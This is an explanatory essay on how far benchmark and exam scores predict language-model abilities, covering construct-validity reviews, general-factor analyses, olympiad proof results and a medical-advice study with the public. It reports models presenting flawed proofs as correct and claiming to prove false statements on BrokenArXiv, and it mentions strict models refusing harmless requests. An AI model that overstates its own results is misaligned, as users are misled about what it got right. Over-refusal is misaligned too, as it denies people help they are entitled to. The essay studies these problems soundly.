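Ernest Davis, whose point about exams the Aristo team repeated, argues in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) that examiners leave out whatever every pupil knows, because questions about it would not separate strong pupils from weak ones. No science exam asks whether a watermelon fits into a sandwich bag, or whether a warm room gets colder when someone opens a window in winter. A pupil who can apply the laws of thermodynamics certainly knows these things, but a machine that can apply them may not.

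Davis found that only eight of the 75 questions in a practice test for the SAT physics exam drew on knowledge of the real world, most of them very slightly. In the best example, a passenger on a plane with closed window shades hangs a ring from a chain and sees the chain point straight at the floor. The solver has to infer that the plane is either standing still or flying at constant velocity, which takes some idea of how a cabin floor lies relative to the ground.

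Davis concluded that a program could pass exams like the Regents with very little everyday knowledge. Aristo's results later supported this, as the program did well on the Regents questions but failed to keep count of objects. Most of Aristo's improvement came from general language models, though Davis had expected that passing would require major advances in representing knowledge and reasoning.

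The argument concerns what an exam can show, so it isn't evidence that current models lack everyday knowledge. Testing for such a gap requires questions that people find easy, such as those in Kangaroo 2025, a picture-based mathematics contest for middle-school pupils that people find much easier than the AIME. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3% on Kangaroo 2025, lower than its 78.3% on much harder competition problems. GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% on Kangaroo, so the best model of spring 2026 had largely overcome this weakness. Results on the German medical exams were similar. Some models had large gaps between their scores on text and image questions, and a question's difficulty for students was only weakly related to its difficulty for models.

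### How often benchmark authors defend their claims

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over three quarters of the benchmark papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers gave some evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

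Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of whether a model can answer grade-school mathematics questions, but they want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. They also note that AIME contestants aren't allowed to use calculators, so the setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

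The review found that authors rarely check what their scores mean, but it did not measure how often the scores are misleading. A benchmark may predict real performance well even if nobody has tested whether it does. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The case for a shared ability

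However, models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If one underlying ability explains this, a robust exam score should also help predict performance on many other tasks.

Epoch AI compared how at least 15 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with that correlation agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 77% of the time. The median correlation was 0.79 (about 80% agreement) for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 (about 75%) for benchmarks in different categories.

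Factor analysis identifies a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Using a closely related method, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. On tests of human intelligence, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60%, so the differences between models lie more along a single dimension than the differences between people do.

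The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which is similar to item response theory but rates the difficulty of whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the ratings closely reproduce the actual scores. Someone who knows a model's results on a few benchmarks can therefore make a good guess at the rest.

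### What the correlations leave open

#### Age and size

Some of the correlation between exam scores and performance on other tasks comes from comparing very old models with very new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test. The correlation can be much weaker among models of the same generation, which are the ones a buyer has to choose between.

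Krakauer compared models from two periods on four benchmarks. The main factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop may be real, but four models are far too few to establish it. With four models, the largest factor must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common.

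Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. He also explains why high correlations are not enough for construct validity. Two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz. Otherwise, the scores are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Epoch AI's figures of 0.79 and 0.68 show only a small difference of this kind.

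This objection applies more to the names of the tests than to their use for prediction. If larger models are better at everything, an exam score still predicts their other results, whatever it measures. Kearns's own statistical model, which separates size from ability, predicted scores on tests he had left out more accurately than an existing method that doesn't separate the two.

#### One ability or many

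Epoch AI describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But for a task that no developer has worked on, exam scores would predict performance well only in the deep world.

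A smaller pattern in the data slightly supports the contingent view. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a second factor of borderline significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating software but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents.

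Other sets of tests produce more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and split broad abilities such as reasoning into several narrower ones, including understanding long documents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, and that three factors were needed to describe the results well. One of the eight, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, correlated negatively with tests of refusing harmful requests, because a strict model tends to refuse both. The single factor found on tests of knowledge and problem-solving therefore does not extend to every kind of behaviour.

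#### Order and level

A correlation also doesn't show how well models will do on the second task. If every model scored exactly 60 points lower on it than on the exam, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with 90% on the exam would get 30% on the task. The models' ranking may be enough for choosing between them, but deciding whether to rely on a model at all requires testing it on the task itself.

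### From final answers to proofs

The AIME requires only numerical answers, but the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which contestants qualify partly through the AIME, requires complete proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six problems from the March 2025 USAMO to 11 reasoning models, four times each. Graders with experience of national olympiad teams or selection marked each proof out of 7, with two graders per proof.

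A version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest had the highest score, 12.6 points out of 42 (30%). Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points (about 25%), although Balunovic and colleagues measured its accuracy on AIME 2025 at 87.5%, above the level of the top 1% of human contestants.

The olympiad is also harder than the AIME, so lower scores were to be expected, but the mistakes suggest that difficulty was not the only cause. Models often checked a few small cases and concluded that the pattern always held, which can be enough to find a numerical answer but is not a proof. One problem asked for all the whole numbers k with a certain property. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, then gave "2" as its final answer, apparently because training had led it to finish with a single boxed result. The models nearly always presented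 their solutions as correct, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem.

#### One year later

In 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the new olympiad. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena team had three language models grade the proofs and then reviewed all of them by hand. The table compares seven models' scores on these proofs with their results on final-answer competition problems and on BrokenArXiv, the test in which models are asked to prove false statements. All figures are percentages.

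| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 37.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 13.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 | 9.2 |

A somewhat easier exam could not plausibly explain the rise in scores from 30% or less to 98%. The models tested in 2025 therefore did poorly because they lacked an ability that language models can have. By October 29, 2026, four systems had reached 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a separate test of mathematical proofs written in a form that a computer can check.

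The recovery doesn't show that skill at final answers turned into skill at proofs by itself, because developers may have trained the newer models on proofs, as they would have to in Epoch AI's contingent world. One model can also still beat another on final answers and lose to it on proofs. In the table, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on final answers but almost 14 points worse on proofs. The olympiad has only six problems, though, so a single problem could account for a difference of that size, and the MathArena team warns against using the olympiad to rank models.

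Across the seven models, the rank correlation is 0.86 between final-answer and proof scores, and 0.75 between final-answer and BrokenArXiv scores. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's median for pairs of benchmarks. Final-answer scores therefore predict fairly well which model will do better on BrokenArXiv, but not how well any of them will do. Six of the seven models claimed to prove most of BrokenArXiv's false statements.

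GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. It wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove 62% of the false statements. Unlike a researcher with a new conjecture, an exam contestant can safely assume that a statement they are asked to prove is true, so olympiad organizers have no reason to test whether contestants would notice a false one. The gap was narrowing, since GPT-5.5 failed on only 28% of the false statements.

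### Medical advice to the public

A medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), changed who used the model's answer, whereas the proof tests change what the model has to produce. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults in 2024 and gave each of them up to two of ten written scenarios that asked them to imagine having certain symptoms. Participants named the medical conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

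The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Each group gave 600 responses.

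The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

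Part of the first gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists many possibilities has more chances to be correct than a participant, who named 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring can't explain why participants with a model did worse than those without one.

#### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 99% when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the participant added more symptoms later.

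Participants then failed to pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than choosing among the suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model advised one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

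The doctors wrote the scenarios for the study, so the models could not have memorized them. The models' success in naming conditions is good evidence that their medical knowledge carries over to new cases. The benefit did not carry over to people who have the symptoms but lack the training to know which ones matter. Even with no user involved, knowledge of conditions was not enough for choosing a course of action. Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming conditions, with 99.2%, and the worst at choosing what to do, with 48.8%.

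#### Exam scores and results with users

The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions to see whether exam questions could have predicted these results. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the questions about that scenario's conditions with its users' scores, which gave 30 pairs. The MedQA score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30 pairs, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

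The researchers also found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores. This finding is less reliable than the difference in level, because some of the exam scores rest on very few questions. Only six questions were about tinnitus, so a score of 80% on them has a standard error of about 16 points, and noise of that size would hide a moderate correlation. The study also included only three models, too few to show whether a model with a better exam score generally helps its users more.

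When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than human participants did. Its results for each scenario also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard, so the simulations could not replace testing with people.

All three models date from 2024. Only a repeat of the study with current models and new participants could show whether this gap has closed, as the gap in proofs did. A model could help its users more by asking about missing symptoms before it suggests anything, as a doctor would, and by making clear which condition is most likely. MedQA scores would not reflect either improvement, because the questions supply the symptoms at the start and the model only has to choose a letter.
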